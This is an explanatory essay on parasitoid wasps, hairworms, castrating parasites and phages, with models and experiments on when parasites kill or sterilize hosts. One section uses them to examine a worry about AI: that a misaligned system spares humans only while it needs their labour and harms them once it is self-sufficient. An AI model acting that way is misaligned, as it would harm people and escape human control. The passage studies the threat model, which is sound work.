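# Parasitoids, parasitic castrators and obligate host-killers as a test of whether dependence protects a host

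## What these organisms do, and the claim they are used to test

A parasitoid is an organism whose young develop on or in a single host and normally kill it. Most known parasitoids are insects, and most of those are wasps. *Proximal Remote Sensing to Non-destructively Detect and Diagnose Physiological Responses*, a study of parasitized insect larvae, cites estimates of more than 200,000 species in the Hymenoptera, the order that includes wasps. Some flies, beetles, worms and fungi have evolved the same habit independently. Among other parasites, parasitic castrators sterilize the host and live on in it, while obligate killers must kill it to release their offspring. All of these organisms need a living host for part of their lives, yet they leave it dead or sterile. They therefore bear on an idea raised in arguments about artificial intelligence, that a party is safe as long as others depend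 on it.

The wasp *Cotesia congregata* and its host, the caterpillar known as the tobacco hornworm (*Manduca sexta*), are among the best-studied pairs. The adult wasp is two to four millimetres long and weighs about 0.2 milligrams. A hornworm in its last larval stage weighs over two grams, more than ten thousand times as much. Agosta, Joshi and Kester (2018), in *Upper thermal limits differ among and within component species*, report that the female typically attacks caterpillars between the second and the early fourth of their five larval stages, and that she can lay up to 300 eggs at one time. She lays the eggs in a few seconds and injects with them a virus that suppresses the caterpillar's immune defences.

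*Developmental timing of extreme temperature events (heat waves) disrupts host–parasitoid interactions* (Moore, Hill and Kingsolver, 2022) gives the timing of wasp development in caterpillars attacked on the first day of their third larval stage. Most of the eggs hatch within five days. The wasp larvae live in the caterpillar's blood and feed on it without destroying tissue, while the caterpillar keeps eating. Eight to twelve days after the attack, the caterpillar enters its last larval stage, and by then most of the wasp larvae have entered their second. The wasp larvae then do most of their growing, increasing about 35-fold in mass. If experimenters starve the caterpillar during this period, most of the wasp larvae never emerge.

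The wasp larvae normally leave three to five days after the caterpillar's last moult. Shortly before, they stop it feeding and moving. They cut through its skin with their jaws, moulting once more as they go, in an exit called egression. Each then spins a silk cocoon that stays attached to the caterpillar's body. The caterpillar remains alive while the wasps pupate, but it does not eat again and starves to death. The wasps emerge from their cocoons as flying adults, which live on honey in captivity. They mate, and the females search for caterpillars. The schedule differs between species. *Cotesia vestalis*, a relative that attacks the diamondback moth, takes 11 days from egg to adult, seven inside the host and four as a pupa, according to *Comparative Transcriptome Analysis Reveals Sex-Based Differences*.

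### Host-killers and castrators among the parasites

Parasitism has evolved several hundred times among eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus. Poulin and Randhawa (2013), in *Evolution of parasitism along convergent lines*, argue that all these lineages have converged on only six strategies, which differ in how many hosts the parasite needs per generation and what it does to them.

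| Strategy | What the parasite does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitoid | Grows large in its host and almost always kills it on emerging | Parasitoid wasps and flies, hairworms, *Cordyceps* fungi |
| Parasitic castrator | Stops the host's reproduction early in the infection and uses the resources this frees | Rhizocephalan barnacles, young flukes in snails, strepsipteran insects |
| Directly transmitted parasite | Uses one host per generation and does more harm the more parasites there are | Lice, mites, many roundworms |
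| Trophically transmitted parasite | Passes through two or more host species and reaches the last when it eats the one before | Tapeworms, most flukes, *Toxoplasma* |
| Vector-transmitted parasite | Alternates between a vertebrate and a biting animal that carries it | Malaria parasites, trypanosomes |
| Micropredator | Takes small meals from many hosts | Mosquitoes, ticks, leeches, vampire bats |

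Hairworms are parasitoids only distantly related to the wasps. Lafferty and Kuris (2012), in *Ecological consequences of manipulative parasites*, describe one that lives in Japanese camel crickets. The adult worms live in streams and do not feed. Their larvae get into aquatic insects such as mayflies, which later die on the forest floor, where crickets eat them. Inside the cricket, the worm grows by consuming nearly all of the non-essential fat and the reproductive organs. It then causes the cricket to seek water. Infected crickets are 20 times more likely than uninfected ones to fall into a stream. In the water, the worm bursts out and swims off to find a mate, while the cricket dies on the surface.

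A parasitic castrator stops all or nearly all of its host's reproduction and lives on the resources that this frees. The barnacle *Sacculina* does this to crabs, and the young stages of many flukes do it to snails. A castrator sterilizes its host early in the relationship, whereas a parasitoid kills its host at the end. Poulin and Randhawa make early castration part of the definition, and Lafferty and Kuris observe that the host's reproduction often stops soon after infection. The crab or snail then goes on living and feeding, while the parasite uses energy that would otherwise have gone into eggs or sperm.

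An obligate killer can release its offspring only by killing its host. The bacterium *Pasteuria ramosa*, for example, forms spores inside water fleas, and its infectious period begins only when the host dies. *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* reports that infections that kill early yield few or no spores, so the bacterium needs its host to live for a time before dying.

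An "obligate killer" is a parasite whose offspring can get out only when the host dies, and the term can apply to parasites in more than one of the six strategies. *Pasteuria*, for example, is an obligate killer that also castrates its host, the water flea. *Cotesia congregata* is a textbook parasitoid, but it is not an obligate killer in the strict sense, because its larvae leave the caterpillar while it is still alive. Theorists often pass over this difference. *Host phenology can drive the evolution of intermediate virulence strategies* models a parasite that must kill its host to release its progeny, and gives insects attacked by ichneumonid wasps as an example of hosts that are open to infection only briefly. The simplification may do no harm in a population model, but it matters a good deal for an argument about why hosts die. If the larvae can leave a living host, the death that follows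 needs an explanation other than the release of offspring.

The boundary with ordinary parasitism is not sharp either. In *Definitions of parasitism, considering its potentially opposing effects*, Rózsa and Garay (2023) describe a continuum from mild to lethal infections, and a given pair of species can shift along it over time and from place to place. They add that parasites depend on their hosts and not the other way round.

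### Hosts that stop growing and hosts that carry on

Entomologists divide parasitoids by whether the host keeps developing after the attack. Idiobionts stop the host's development immediately, usually by paralysing it. Koinobionts, such as *Cotesia congregata*, let the host keep feeding and growing for a time.

*Spathius agrili*, a Chinese wasp that attacks the emerald ash borer, is an idiobiont. *Biology and Behavior of Spathius agrili* describes how the female walks over the trunk of an ash tree, tapping the bark with her antennae until she finds a beetle larva in its tunnel underneath. She pushes her egg-laying tube through the bark, paralyses the larva with venom and lays between one and 35 eggs on its surface. The young attach to the larva and feed from the outside. By the time they spin their cocoons, little more than a thin thread of it is left.

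*Host Specificity and Temporal and Seasonal Shifts in Host Preference*, a study of a wasp that attacks spiders, explains that the host's size when attacked fixes an idiobiont's food supply, whereas a koinobiont's depends on how much the host goes on to eat and grow. A koinobiont larva therefore benefits if its host keeps functioning. Many koinobionts also change the host's growth, hormones, immunity or behaviour to suit their own development, which is called host regulation. *Transforming hosts into nurseries and nutrients* contrasts these "regulators" with "conformers", which fit their development to the host's.

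An idiobiont larva depends on its host just as much as a koinobiont larva does. *Post-Egression Host Tissue Feeding is Another Strategy of Host Regulation* points out that the young of many parasitoids take all their food from one host, which their mother chose, and cannot move to another. This is true of both the larvae on the paralysed beetle larva and those in the hornworm. Yet the hornworm goes on eating and growing for another couple of weeks, while the beetle larva does neither. So even among close relatives, how much a parasite needs its host does not determine how the host fares. That seems to depend on whether the parasite benefits from things only an active host can do, such as finding more food.

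### One wasp's need and its descendants' need

An adult *Cotesia* no longer needs the caterpillar it grew up in, so its individual dependence, the need of one organism for its own host, has ended. The species still depends on caterpillars, because the wasp's eggs will develop only inside another one. This need for new hosts in every generation can be called lineage dependence. The wasp has some flexibility in which hosts it uses. Agosta and colleagues mention reports that *Cotesia congregata* attacks about 14 other species in the hornworm's family, so it could survive the loss of one host species but not the loss of all of them.

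Self-sufficiency here means the ability to survive and reproduce without the party previously relied on. The adult wasp meets half of this standard, since it can feed itself, fly and mate, but will leave no descendants without caterpillars. The adult hairworm is similar, except that it does not feed and lives on what it took from the cricket.

An infection that harms individual hosts need not slow the growth of their lineage, as Rózsa and Garay show with a small calculation. In their example, uninfected hosts live for two years and leave four offspring at the end, while infected hosts live for one year and leave two. Infection has halved both lifespan and fertility. Starting from one host of each kind, the uninfected line numbers 1, 1, 4, 4 and 16 in successive years, and the infected line 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The infected line keeps up because its members breed sooner. Earlier breeding cannot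 compensate when a host dies as a caterpillar or loses its reproductive organs before it has bred, because that host leaves no offspring.

Poulin and Randhawa note that parasitoids typically occur in only a small proportion of a host population. Their explanation is that a highly lethal parasite that infected most of its hosts would not have persisted, so the species alive today are those their host populations could sustain. This selection among species gives no reason to expect an individual larva to do less harm to the caterpillar it is in.

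### The worry about AI, and four questions

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals other than those its developers intended. Any such system now relies on people to run power stations, make chips, and build and repair data centres. The worry is that a misaligned system able to plan ahead would leave humans unharmed while it needed this work, and would lose its reason to do so once machines could do the work instead. Human usefulness would then only have delayed the harm. Parasitoids are an apparent precedent, since a parasitoid keeps its host alive while it grows and no longer needs it once it can fly. The comparison involves several separate claims, and the biological evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

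Hosts differ in how far they are spared while the parasite needs them. The hornworm continues to live, eat and grow, but the beetle larva under the bark is paralysed within moments. A castrated crab survives but can no longer reproduce, and the cricket has already lost its reproductive organs while it is still walking about the forest. Any claim that dependence protects a host has to specify whether it protects life, growth or reproduction, and for how long.

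It is hard to establish whether the host dies when the parasitoid stops needing it, because the need may outlast the feeding. Grosman, Janssen and colleagues (2008), in *Parasitoid Increases Survival of Its Pupae by Inducing Hosts to Fight Predators*, studied a Brazilian wasp of the genus *Glyptapanteles*. Up to 80 of its larvae leave a single caterpillar, which then stops feeding, stays beside the cocoons and strikes at approaching predators with violent swings of its head. When the researchers removed the caterpillars in the field, about twice as many of the pupae died. The caterpillars themselves died six or seven days after the larvae had left, soon after the adult wasps emerged. Their deaths therefore came close to the end of the need only if the need lasted until the adults emerged. The timing fits less well in other species. *A species-level taxonomic review and host associations of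 Glyptapanteles* mentions wasps of the genus *Microplitis* whose hosts may keep moving and feeding, sometimes for weeks, after the larvae emerge. It also lists four *Glyptapanteles* species whose hosts were still alive after the larvae emerged, but nobody recorded when those caterpillars died.

Even if hosts always died just as the parasitoid stopped needing them, the timing would not show whether the end of the need caused the death or the last use did. The worry about AI requires a host that dies because it is no longer useful, but many parasitoids kill the host by using it. According to *Is direct bodyguard manipulation a parasitoid-induced stress sleep?*, the ancestral habit among koinobionts is to eat most of the host's tissues before pupating, which kills the host. The nearest human parallel would be a system that harms people while it is still extracting something from them, which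 is a different danger from being discarded.

The host's death may also follow from damage done much earlier. Moore and colleagues exposed parasitized hornworms to a heat wave while the wasps were still eggs, and in nearly every caterpillar no wasps emerged. None of the hosts pupated, although the experimenters culled those that were still larvae three weeks after their last moult. Some reached 20 grams, compared with the usual one to five grams when wasps emerge, and those that grew to more than ten grams contained no wasp larvae. Moore and colleagues suggest that the virus injected with the eggs had gone on blocking pupation. If they are right, that injection doomed these caterpillars, and no living wasp remained inside them that could have stopped needing its host.

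The comparison is most strained on whether a lineage ever stops needing its hosts. People worry that an AI system could become permanently able to maintain and reproduce itself without human help. A wasp that flies away from a dying caterpillar has no such independence, because its species still needs hosts and would die out with any generation that destroyed them all. A closer biological counterpart to the AI case would be a lineage of host-killers that gave up living hosts altogether and either returned to a free life or took to some other food. Establishing whether any lineage has done so requires evidence from its evolutionary history, not just observations of a single wasp and its caterpillar.

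## Mathematical models of when to kill or sterilize a host

Natural selection favours traits that leave more offspring in the short term, even if they ruin the environment for later generations. As *Host phenology can drive the evolution of intermediate virulence strategies* (MacDonald, Akçay and Brisson, 2022) explains, this is why biologists no longer favour the idea that parasites evolve to do less and less harm because a lineage that destroyed its hosts would leave later generations nothing to live on. To explain slow killing, biologists now have to identify a benefit that the parasite itself, or its immediate offspring, gets from a living host.

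Theorists look for that gain by comparing strategies, which are inherited traits such as a tendency to kill the host after 30 days. The best strategy is the one that leaves the most descendants. The mathematics does not require a larva or a virus to foresee anything.

### Growth inside the host against the risk of losing it

An obligate killer that kills its host at once releases few offspring. If it waits, a predator may eat the host or the host may die of something else, and the models usually assume that the parasite then releases no offspring. In *Optimal killing for obligate killers*, Ebert and Weisser (1997) gave the best time to kill as the moment when the parasite's per-capita growth rate inside the host has fallen to the host's background mortality rate.

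The derivation is short. Let N(t) be the number of parasites in the host at time t after infection, and let m be the background mortality. The chance that the host is still alive at time t is e^(−mt), so a parasite that kills at time t releases on average

N(t)e^(−mt)

offspring. The logarithm of this quantity is ln N(t) − mt. It rises for as long as the per-capita growth rate, (dN/dt)/N, exceeds m, and falls afterwards. The best killing time is the moment when the two are equal.

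To get a number out of the rule, one needs a growth curve. The logistic curve is a common choice: dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where r is the growth rate while parasites are few and K is the largest number the host can hold. Per-capita growth is then r(1 − N/K), which declines as the host fills up. Setting it equal to m gives the number of parasites at which to kill:

N* = K(1 − m/r)

With no background mortality, the parasite should wait until the host is full. The target number of parasites shrinks as background mortality, m, approaches r, and once m exceeds r, the parasite gains nothing by waiting. An infection that starts from a single parasite reaches the target at time t* = (1/r) ln[(K − 1)(r − m)/m].

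Suppose that r is 0.5 a day and K is 10 million. The table gives the best strategy at four levels of background mortality.

| Background mortality (per day) | Parasites at the best killing time | Best killing time | Chance that the host lives that long | Average number released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.8 million | 40 days | 67% | 6.6 million |
| 0.05 | 9 million | 37 days | 16% | 1.4 million |
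| 0.25 | 5 million | 32 days | 0.03% | 1,600 |
| 0.45 | 1 million | 28 days | 0.0004% | 4 |

Raising background mortality from 0.05 to 0.25 brings the killing forward by less than five days. A single founder has to double about 23 times to reach ten million, and for most of that time the parasites grow at close to 0.5 a day. This is well above either level of mortality, so killing would be premature in both cases. The difference in mortality matters only in the last days, when crowding slows growth. The number of founders affects the host's lifespan much more. An infection that began with 1,000 parasites would reach the same nine million in about 23 days, and the host would die two weeks sooner even though it was worth just as much to the parasite.

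With a growth curve of this shape, selection acts more strongly against killing the host too early than against killing it too late. At a mortality of 0.05, a parasite that kills eight days too early loses about three-quarters of its expected offspring, while one that kills eight days too late loses about a quarter.

The prediction about background mortality also applies to parasites that do not have to kill. According to *Effects of shortened host life span on the evolution of parasite life*, if hosts die young of other causes, a parasite has less future transmission to lose, so selection should generally favour faster growth, earlier transmission and more harm. *Empirical Support for Optimal Virulence in a Castrating Parasite* reports that there is a best killing time for *Pasteuria* in the water fleas it infects.

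The formula assumes that one strain gets everything the host can yield. When unrelated strains share a host, a slow killer loses part of that yield to faster competitors, so the host's future yield can favour slower killing only if the parasite has a good chance of getting it. In *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*, Leggett, Wild and colleagues (2017) explain that this competition tends to favour faster growth and a shorter killing time. Their experiment with a bacterial virus suggests that a shortage of hosts can do the same.

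Parasitoid wasps fit the rule less well than bacteria do. *Cotesia congregata* larvae grow but do not multiply, since their number is set when the mother lays her eggs. They also leave the caterpillar while it is still alive, so the rule can predict when they should leave but cannot explain why the caterpillar dies afterwards.

### Viruses of bacteria, and the cost of a long generation

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. Most phages release their offspring by bursting the cell, a process called lysis. *A common, non-optimal phenotypic endpoint in experimental adaptations of bacteriophage lysis time* likens them to salmon and agaves, which also breed only once. The time a phage takes to kill its host is called its lysis time, and the number of new viruses released is its burst size.

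Phages do not follow the logistic curve. After infection there is a delay, the eclipse, before the first new virus is complete. From then on the cell turns out viruses at a roughly constant rate, because its ribosomes, the structures that make proteins, are already working at capacity, as Smith, Hunter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Live and let die*. If B is the number of viruses made per minute and ε is the length of the eclipse, a phage with lysis time l has a burst size of

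b = B(l − ε)

for any l longer than ε. *Inferring single-cell heterogeneity of bacteriophage lysis-associated life-history traits from population-scale dynamics* supports this straight line for infections lasting between five and ten hours, and expects it to flatten in longer ones as the cell runs out of material.

If viruses accumulate in the cell at a constant rate, a phage that waits longer before lysis always releases more of them, but it completes fewer generations in a given time. In *Evolutionarily Optimal Phage Life-History Traits*, Roughgarden (2026) gives lambda, a phage of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, a rate of 7.7 viruses a minute after an eclipse of 28 minutes. Roughgarden assumes, for illustration, that one in ten released viruses infects a new cell. One infection lasting 91 minutes then yields 485 viruses. A phage with half the lysis time completes two generations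 in the same 91 minutes. Its first burst yields about 135 viruses, of which 13 or 14 infect new cells, and those cells together yield about 1,800.

In general, if a fraction a of released viruses infect a new cell, the number of viruses multiplies by ba every l minutes, and the lineage grows at a rate of ln(ba)/l. This rate is highest when

1/(l − ε) = ln(ba)/l

The left side is the proportional rate at which viruses increase inside the cell, and the right side is the growth rate of the whole lineage. With Roughgarden's figures, both equal about 5.7 percent a minute when the lysis time is 45.5 minutes.

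This is the Ebert–Weisser rule with a different reason for not waiting. Ebert and Weisser's parasite kills because the host may die first, whereas Roughgarden's phage kills because its offspring could already be multiplying elsewhere. A parasite under both pressures should kill when its per-capita growth rate in the host falls to the sum of the host's background mortality rate and the lineage's growth rate. It would therefore kill sooner in an expanding epidemic than in a steady one, even if background mortality were the same in both.

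Roughgarden contrasts the new result with an older one for steady populations of phages and bacteria. In the older model, if the eclipse is negligible, the best lysis time is 1/m, where m is the bacterial death rate. A stock that rises linearly from zero has a per-capita growth rate of 1/l at time l, so the best time is again when growth equals mortality. Roughgarden prefers the model for growing populations because storms and other disturbances keep natural populations in cycles of boom and bust. The older model better suits a laboratory vessel with a steady supply of nutrients.

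The supply of new hosts also affects when it is best to kill the current one. Without an eclipse, the best lysis time in Roughgarden's model is 2.718/(Ba), so it lengthens when released viruses are less likely to infect another cell. With lambda's eclipse included, cutting that chance from 10 percent to 5.2 percent lengthens the best lysis time by about five minutes and raises the burst from 135 viruses to 177. The 5.2 percent figure brings the model close to an experiment in which the fittest strain had a lysis time of 51 minutes. But Roughgarden had no measurement of the infection chance and adjusted it to fit the experiment, so the agreement is weak evidence for the model. The more modest claim that some intermediate lysis time is best has better support, for instance from *An Optimal Lysis Time Maximizes Bacteriophage Fitness in Quasi-Continuous Culture* (Kannoly, Singh and Dennehy, 2022).

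*Look Who's Talking* similarly argues that lysis times of many hours are a particular disadvantage when uninfected bacteria are plentiful. It also describes phages that can delay lysis rather than keep to a fixed time.

Some phages, called temperate phages, can insert their genome into the bacterium's instead of killing it, and the bacterium then copies the viral genome every time it divides. In Roughgarden's example, the bacterial population grows by about 3.5 percent a minute. If fewer than about 3 percent of released viruses infected a new cell, even a phage that killed at the best time would multiply more slowly than the bacteria, and a temperate phage would do better by staying in its host. The bacterium would then survive, because its division would be the virus's best way to reproduce.

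All these calculations assume that the fastest-growing strategy wins. Smith and colleagues tested this by simulating pairs of phages competing for a limited supply of bacteria, and found that a phage's growth rate on its own could be a poor predictor of which phage won. A phage with more variable lysis times sometimes beat a faster-growing rival, because the variation made it more resilient when bacteria ran short. The single best killing time is therefore an idealization, least reliable where hosts are scarce.

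### Seasons that make waiting pay

In both the logistic and the straight-line models, a parasite waits because waiting gives it more offspring. Earlier models of obligate killers without this benefit predicted immediate killing, since offspring released early can infect more hosts. MacDonald and colleagues built a model in which waiting adds no offspring, and found that a parasite may still do best to keep its host alive for most of the season.

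The hosts in this model resemble insects with one generation a year. They emerge at the start of a season of length T and can be infected only while young. The parasite kills its host after a time t and releases F offspring, regardless of the length of t. By then the surviving hosts are too old to infect, so the offspring must survive outside a host until the next season's hosts emerge. Any offspring still inside a living host when the season ends are lost.

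The logic is easiest to see if all infections happen on the first day. A host survives its background mortality m until time t with probability e^(−mt). If parasites in the open die at rate d, those released at time t survive to the end of the season with probability e^(−d(T − t)). Multiplying these by F gives the number of offspring that reach the end of the season:

Fe^(−dT) × e^((d − m)t)

When d is larger than m, the number of survivors rises with t until the end of the season, then drops to zero. MacDonald and colleagues set d at 2 and m at 0.5 per unit of time, so each further unit spent inside the host multiplies the survivors by about 4.5. The living host benefits the parasite by sheltering it. If the open were safer than the host, with d below m, this simple version would again favour killing the host immediately.

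In the full model, hosts emerge over a period, and the same killing time applies to early and late infections. The parasite still does best by killing shortly before the season ends. A longer season lengthens the wait by the same amount, which suggests that the optimum is a fixed interval before the end. When hosts emerge less synchronously, more infections happen late and selection favours faster killing. That trend reverses slightly when emergence is very spread out, because parasites have become rare by the time the last hosts appear. MacDonald and colleagues also restored the usual link between the length of an infection and the number of offspring it produces. The best killing time moved slightly later if longer infections produced more offspring, and earlier if they produced fewer.

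A natural parallel cited for the model is *Theileria parva*, a tick-borne parasite of cattle. Young ticks pick it up after adult ticks have infected the cow. Where both stages are active at the same time of year, a virulent strain can spread quickly. Where they are active at different times, a milder strain that persists longer in the cow is found instead. This pattern fits the idea that a delay before the next chance to spread favours a longer-lived host. But *Theileria* does not have to kill its host to spread, so it is not a direct test of the model.

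The model applies to a narrow set of cases because it assumes one round of infection a season and the same number of new hosts each year, however many the parasite has killed. MacDonald and colleagues accept that for most diseases the trade-off between harm and transmission is still needed to explain intermediate virulence. A longer life also benefits the host less than it might appear to, because hosts in the model do not reproduce during the season. A host that dies just before the season ends leaves no offspring, despite having lived for nearly its full natural span.

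MacDonald and Brisson (2024), in *Evolution of intermediate latency strategies in seasonal parasites*, removed the requirement to kill the host. In their model, parasites leave a living host after a latency, the time between infection and the release of offspring, and the host may then recover. They also allowed more than one round of infection in a season. With a season of length 4, two latencies were stable, meaning that no parasite with a slightly different latency could displace them. The shorter, 1.31, allows two rounds of infection, and the longer, 2.8, allows one that ends just before the season does. A population that starts with a latency below 1.9 evolves toward the shorter, and one above 1.9 evolves toward the longer. MacDonald and Brisson had found such a pair of strategies in obligate killers in an earlier paper.

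Two parasites in identical surroundings could treat their hosts differently because their ancestors started with different strategies. The shorter-latency strategy also depends more on the trade-off between waiting and output. Without that trade-off, it shrinks to the shortest latency the model allows, while the longer-latency strategy stays intermediate.

MacDonald and Brisson varied how much infection raised the host's death rate and reduced its fertility, and the best latencies hardly changed for either strategy. In these models, selection therefore acts on when the parasite's offspring emerge. An obligate killer's host dies at that time, but waiting would have much the same advantage if the host survived.

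Hosts can evolve in response to parasites. MacDonald and Brisson (2023), in *Parasite-mediated selection on host phenology*, modelled hosts exposed to sterilizing parasites and found that selection can favour a shorter active period or a more spread-out emergence, since both reduce the chance of infection. If the parasite were an obligate killer, a shorter active period would mean fewer infected hosts but would also favour faster killing, so those infected would die sooner.

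### Why castration models favour taking everything

A parasite whose offspring can leave a living host has a different problem, because the host's death ends its transmission. Day (2002), in *The Evolution of Virulence in Vector-Borne and Directly Transmitted Parasites*, worked out the best growth schedule for such a parasite when no rival strain shares its host. The parasite spreads at a rate s(N) that depends on its density N, and the host dies at a rate m + cN, where m is the host's death rate without parasites and c is the extra mortality each parasite causes. In Day's simplest version, the parasite should multiply as fast as it can until it reaches the density at which s(N)/(m + cN) is greatest, and then stop.

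If the rate of spread levels off with density in proportion to N/(h + N), for instance, where h is the density at which it reaches half its maximum, the best density is √(hm/c). Quadrupling background mortality doubles the best density. As with obligate killers, higher background mortality favours more harm to the host. But this parasite holds its density steady while its host lives, and has no best time to kill it.

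Castration theory adds that a host does not spend all its energy on staying alive. Suppose that a parasite takes a share x of the energy its host would have spent on reproduction, and a share y of the energy it needs for survival. Its rate of spread, s(x, y), rises with both. The host's death rate, m + v(y), rises only with y. Over the whole infection the parasite can expect to spread

s(x, y)/(m + v(y))

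times. Taking more of the survival energy speeds transmission but shortens the infection, so the best y may be small. Taking more of the reproductive energy speeds transmission at no cost, so the best x is all of it. If reproduction was itself a drain on the host, stopping it may even lengthen the host's life and add to the parasite's gain.

In *The Evolution of Virulence When Parasites Cause Host Castration and Gigantism*, Ebert, Carius and colleagues (2004) discuss models by Obrebski (1975), Jaenike (1996), and O'Keefe and Antonovics (2002), all of which make total castration the parasite's best strategy. Jaenike even cited incomplete castration as an example of a parasite falling short of its optimum. Ebert and colleagues note that this result assumes that the host's resources limit the parasite's growth and that the resources the host puts into its young reduce what the parasite can produce.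 They set out to test both assumptions in water fleas.

The argument also requires the parasite to reach new hosts by infection. A parasite that passed from parent to offspring would block its own transmission by castrating the parent, just as a temperate phage would lose by stopping its bacterium from dividing.

Hall, Becker and Cáceres (2007), in *Parasitic castration*, modelled the flow of energy through a single host. The host stores energy from its food, then spends a fixed share on growth and upkeep and the rest on reproduction. They compared a "consumer", which only takes energy from the store, with a "castrator", which also diverts energy from reproduction to growth. The castrator's host grew unusually large, lived longer and yielded more parasites. It also began to breed earlier, before the parasite had built up.

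Castration early in an infection may free more energy than a small population of parasites can use. Ebert and colleagues suggest that the host's enlarged body stores the surplus until the parasites are numerous enough to consume it. They note that this only works if infections last a long time.

*Influence of Multiple Infection and Relatedness on Virulence*, a study of a castrating parasite of plants, argues that castrating parasitoids should not evolve to prolong a host's life, because their free-living stage can leave only when the host dies. This is hard to reconcile with the larder idea, though it may hold once the parasite has finished growing. Before then, under the Ebert–Weisser rule, an obligate killer benefits from keeping a castrated host alive, and Ebert and colleagues proposed the larder idea for *Pasteuria*, which both castrates and kills its host.

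### Objections to total castration

Parasites that castrate their hosts completely are relatively rare, according to *Resistance is futile but tolerance can explain why parasites do not always castrate their hosts*, although nearly all parasites should do so if the argument for total castration held for every parasite. The paper looks for the explanation in two kinds of host defence: resistance, which slows the parasite's growth, and tolerance, which limits the damage to the host's fertility without attacking the parasite. When host and parasite evolve together in the model, resistance fails because the parasite evolves until infected hosts have no fertility left, but investment in tolerance can prevent castration. An infected host may therefore keep some of its fertility through its own defences, without any restraint by the parasite.

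Local shortages of hosts may also limit the harm parasites do. Sterilized hosts leave no young for the parasite's offspring to infect, a loss the simple argument omits because it treats the supply of new hosts as fixed. In a well-mixed population, this loss affects all parasites equally, so milder ones gain no advantage. Leggett and colleagues explain that the outcome can differ where parasites infect mainly nearby hosts. A strain that spreads too readily can wipe out its own cluster of hosts, so most models of such populations predict lower transmission and less harm.

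Hall and colleagues caution that a drop in the number of young is not enough to show that a parasite has evolved to castrate its host. In their model, a consumer also lowers its host's fertility, simply because it leaves the host with less energy. They add that existing theory readily, though not always, predicts complete sterilization. In their own model, the severity of the effects depends on how much food the host gets.

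Theorists have also given sterility much less attention than death. Abbate, Kada and Lion (2015), in *Beyond Mortality*, note that researchers in practice usually treat virulence as extra mortality, especially in theoretical work. The case for total castration therefore rests on fewer models than the theory of killing, and it also depends on assumptions about energy that researchers have to check in each host.

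### What makes a host worth keeping

Every obligate killer in these models depends completely on its hosts, yet the best time to kill ranges from immediately to the last days of the season. That time depends on how much more the parasite can get from the particular host and how likely it is to lose the host first. Offspring the parasite has already produced from a host, even millions of them, do not affect the best time to kill it. Waiting another day benefits the parasite only if the proportional gain from that day exceeds the proportional loss it expects from waiting.

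The same reasoning gives a condition for never killing the host. Suppose a parasite has N offspring ready and can either kill the host to release them all or leave it alive and release y offspring a day. With background mortality m, a living host lasts 1/m days on average, so sparing it yields an average of y/m offspring. Sparing is better if y is greater than mN. In the earlier example, with nine million parasites in the host and a mortality of 0.05 a day, the living host would have to supply more than 450,000 offspring a day. If it can keep doing so, killing it never becomes the better choice. This roughly describes a castrated crab that keeps feeding its parasite, but not a host that supplies only one batch of offspring.

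A lineage's need for hosts can protect the current host when a replacement is hard to find. In Roughgarden's model, this difficulty extends the host's life. Even then, the parasite spares only what it can use. A castrator keeps its host alive because it needs a living body to supply its future food, but it takes all the host's reproduction because the host's young do not benefit it. A temperate phage leaves the bacterium's reproduction intact because the phage multiplies along with the bacterium.

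A host that stays useful should therefore last longer, and one that is likely to die soon anyway should get less restraint.

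## Experiments that vary how long the host is kept alive

According to the models, an obligate killer leaves the most offspring if it kills its host at a particular time. Researchers test this by counting the offspring of parasites that kill the same kind of host after different intervals. They have done so with phages, insect viruses and a bacterium that infects water fleas. In some experiments the killing time varied naturally, and in others the researchers changed it by altering a gene. Altering a gene gives better evidence of cause, because a host that happens to live longer may also be healthier and supply more food.

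### Water fleas that die early and late

*Pasteuria ramosa* releases no spores before its host dies, so the number of spores in a dead water flea is the parasite's entire output from that infection. In *Empirical Support for Optimal Virulence in a Castrating Parasite*, Jensen, Little and colleagues (2006) put genetically identical water fleas in separate vials and exposed 141 of them, at two days old, to 20,000 spores each. Another 71 received only ground-up tissue from healthy water fleas. Thirty-nine animals became infected.

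These 39 hosts died at 23 to 74 days old, while the first unexposed animal died at 96 days. Ten of the 39 died before the bacterium had formed any spores. Spore counts were highest in hosts that died at 55 to 60 days and lower in those that died earlier or later. This pattern remained when the researchers excluded infections that had ended too early to produce spores.

The infected water fleas stopped breeding long before they died, at 11 to 19 days old, after one to three clutches and an average of 12 young. The most productive hosts had therefore been sterile for at least five weeks when they died. Jensen and colleagues cite an estimate that one clutch of eggs is equivalent to 4.5 million spores, which would explain why the bacterium benefits from stopping the host's reproduction so early.

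Parasites that killed their hosts early produced few spores because spores take several weeks to develop. The decline in spore counts after 60 days is harder to explain. Each host's spores were counted only once, at death, so the decline does not mean that spores disappeared from hosts as they aged. Jensen and colleagues suggest that bacteria that grow too slowly exploit the host inefficiently, and that old hosts may be a poor resource.

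The vials contained no predators, and background mortality was close to zero. In a pond, water fleas also die of other causes, so under the Ebert–Weisser rule the best time to kill the host would be earlier than the 55 to 60 days found in the laboratory. How much earlier depends on how steeply output is still rising in the weeks before then.

Natural selection can favour a killing time only if the bacterium passes it on. To test whether it does, Jensen and colleagues collected spores from hosts that had died at 25 to 37 days and from hosts that had died at 55 to 67 days. They infected new water fleas with equal doses of each, in 12 jars per type, and watched them until they were 35 days old. Hosts given spores from early killers died at a significantly higher rate. The bacteria came from a single wild water flea, but the researchers had not reduced them to one strain, so faster and slower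 killers could have been present from the start. The experiment shows that part of the difference in killing time carries over to new hosts, but it covered only one transfer, so how long the difference would last is unknown.

The water fleas in the main experiment came from London and the bacterium from northern Germany. In an earlier experiment on hosts and bacteria from the same place, killing times varied by about 20 days, compared with 51 in the main experiment. Bacteria that have evolved with their hosts also rarely kill them before forming any spores. The unfamiliar pairing made the effect of timing easier to detect, but it probably also produced more failed infections than a natural population would.

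*The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* (Ben-Ami, 2017) analyses a much larger dataset of 938 infected water fleas. Each carried one of two pure strains of *Pasteuria*, one of three field samples that could contain several strains, or a mixture. Output rose with the host's lifespan to a peak, at about 50 to 55 days after exposure for the field samples and 65 to 70 days for the pure strains. It then levelled off or dipped slightly before rising above the first peak in the hosts that died last. The exception was the German sample, which Jensen and colleagues had also used. Its output again rose to a single peak and then fell.

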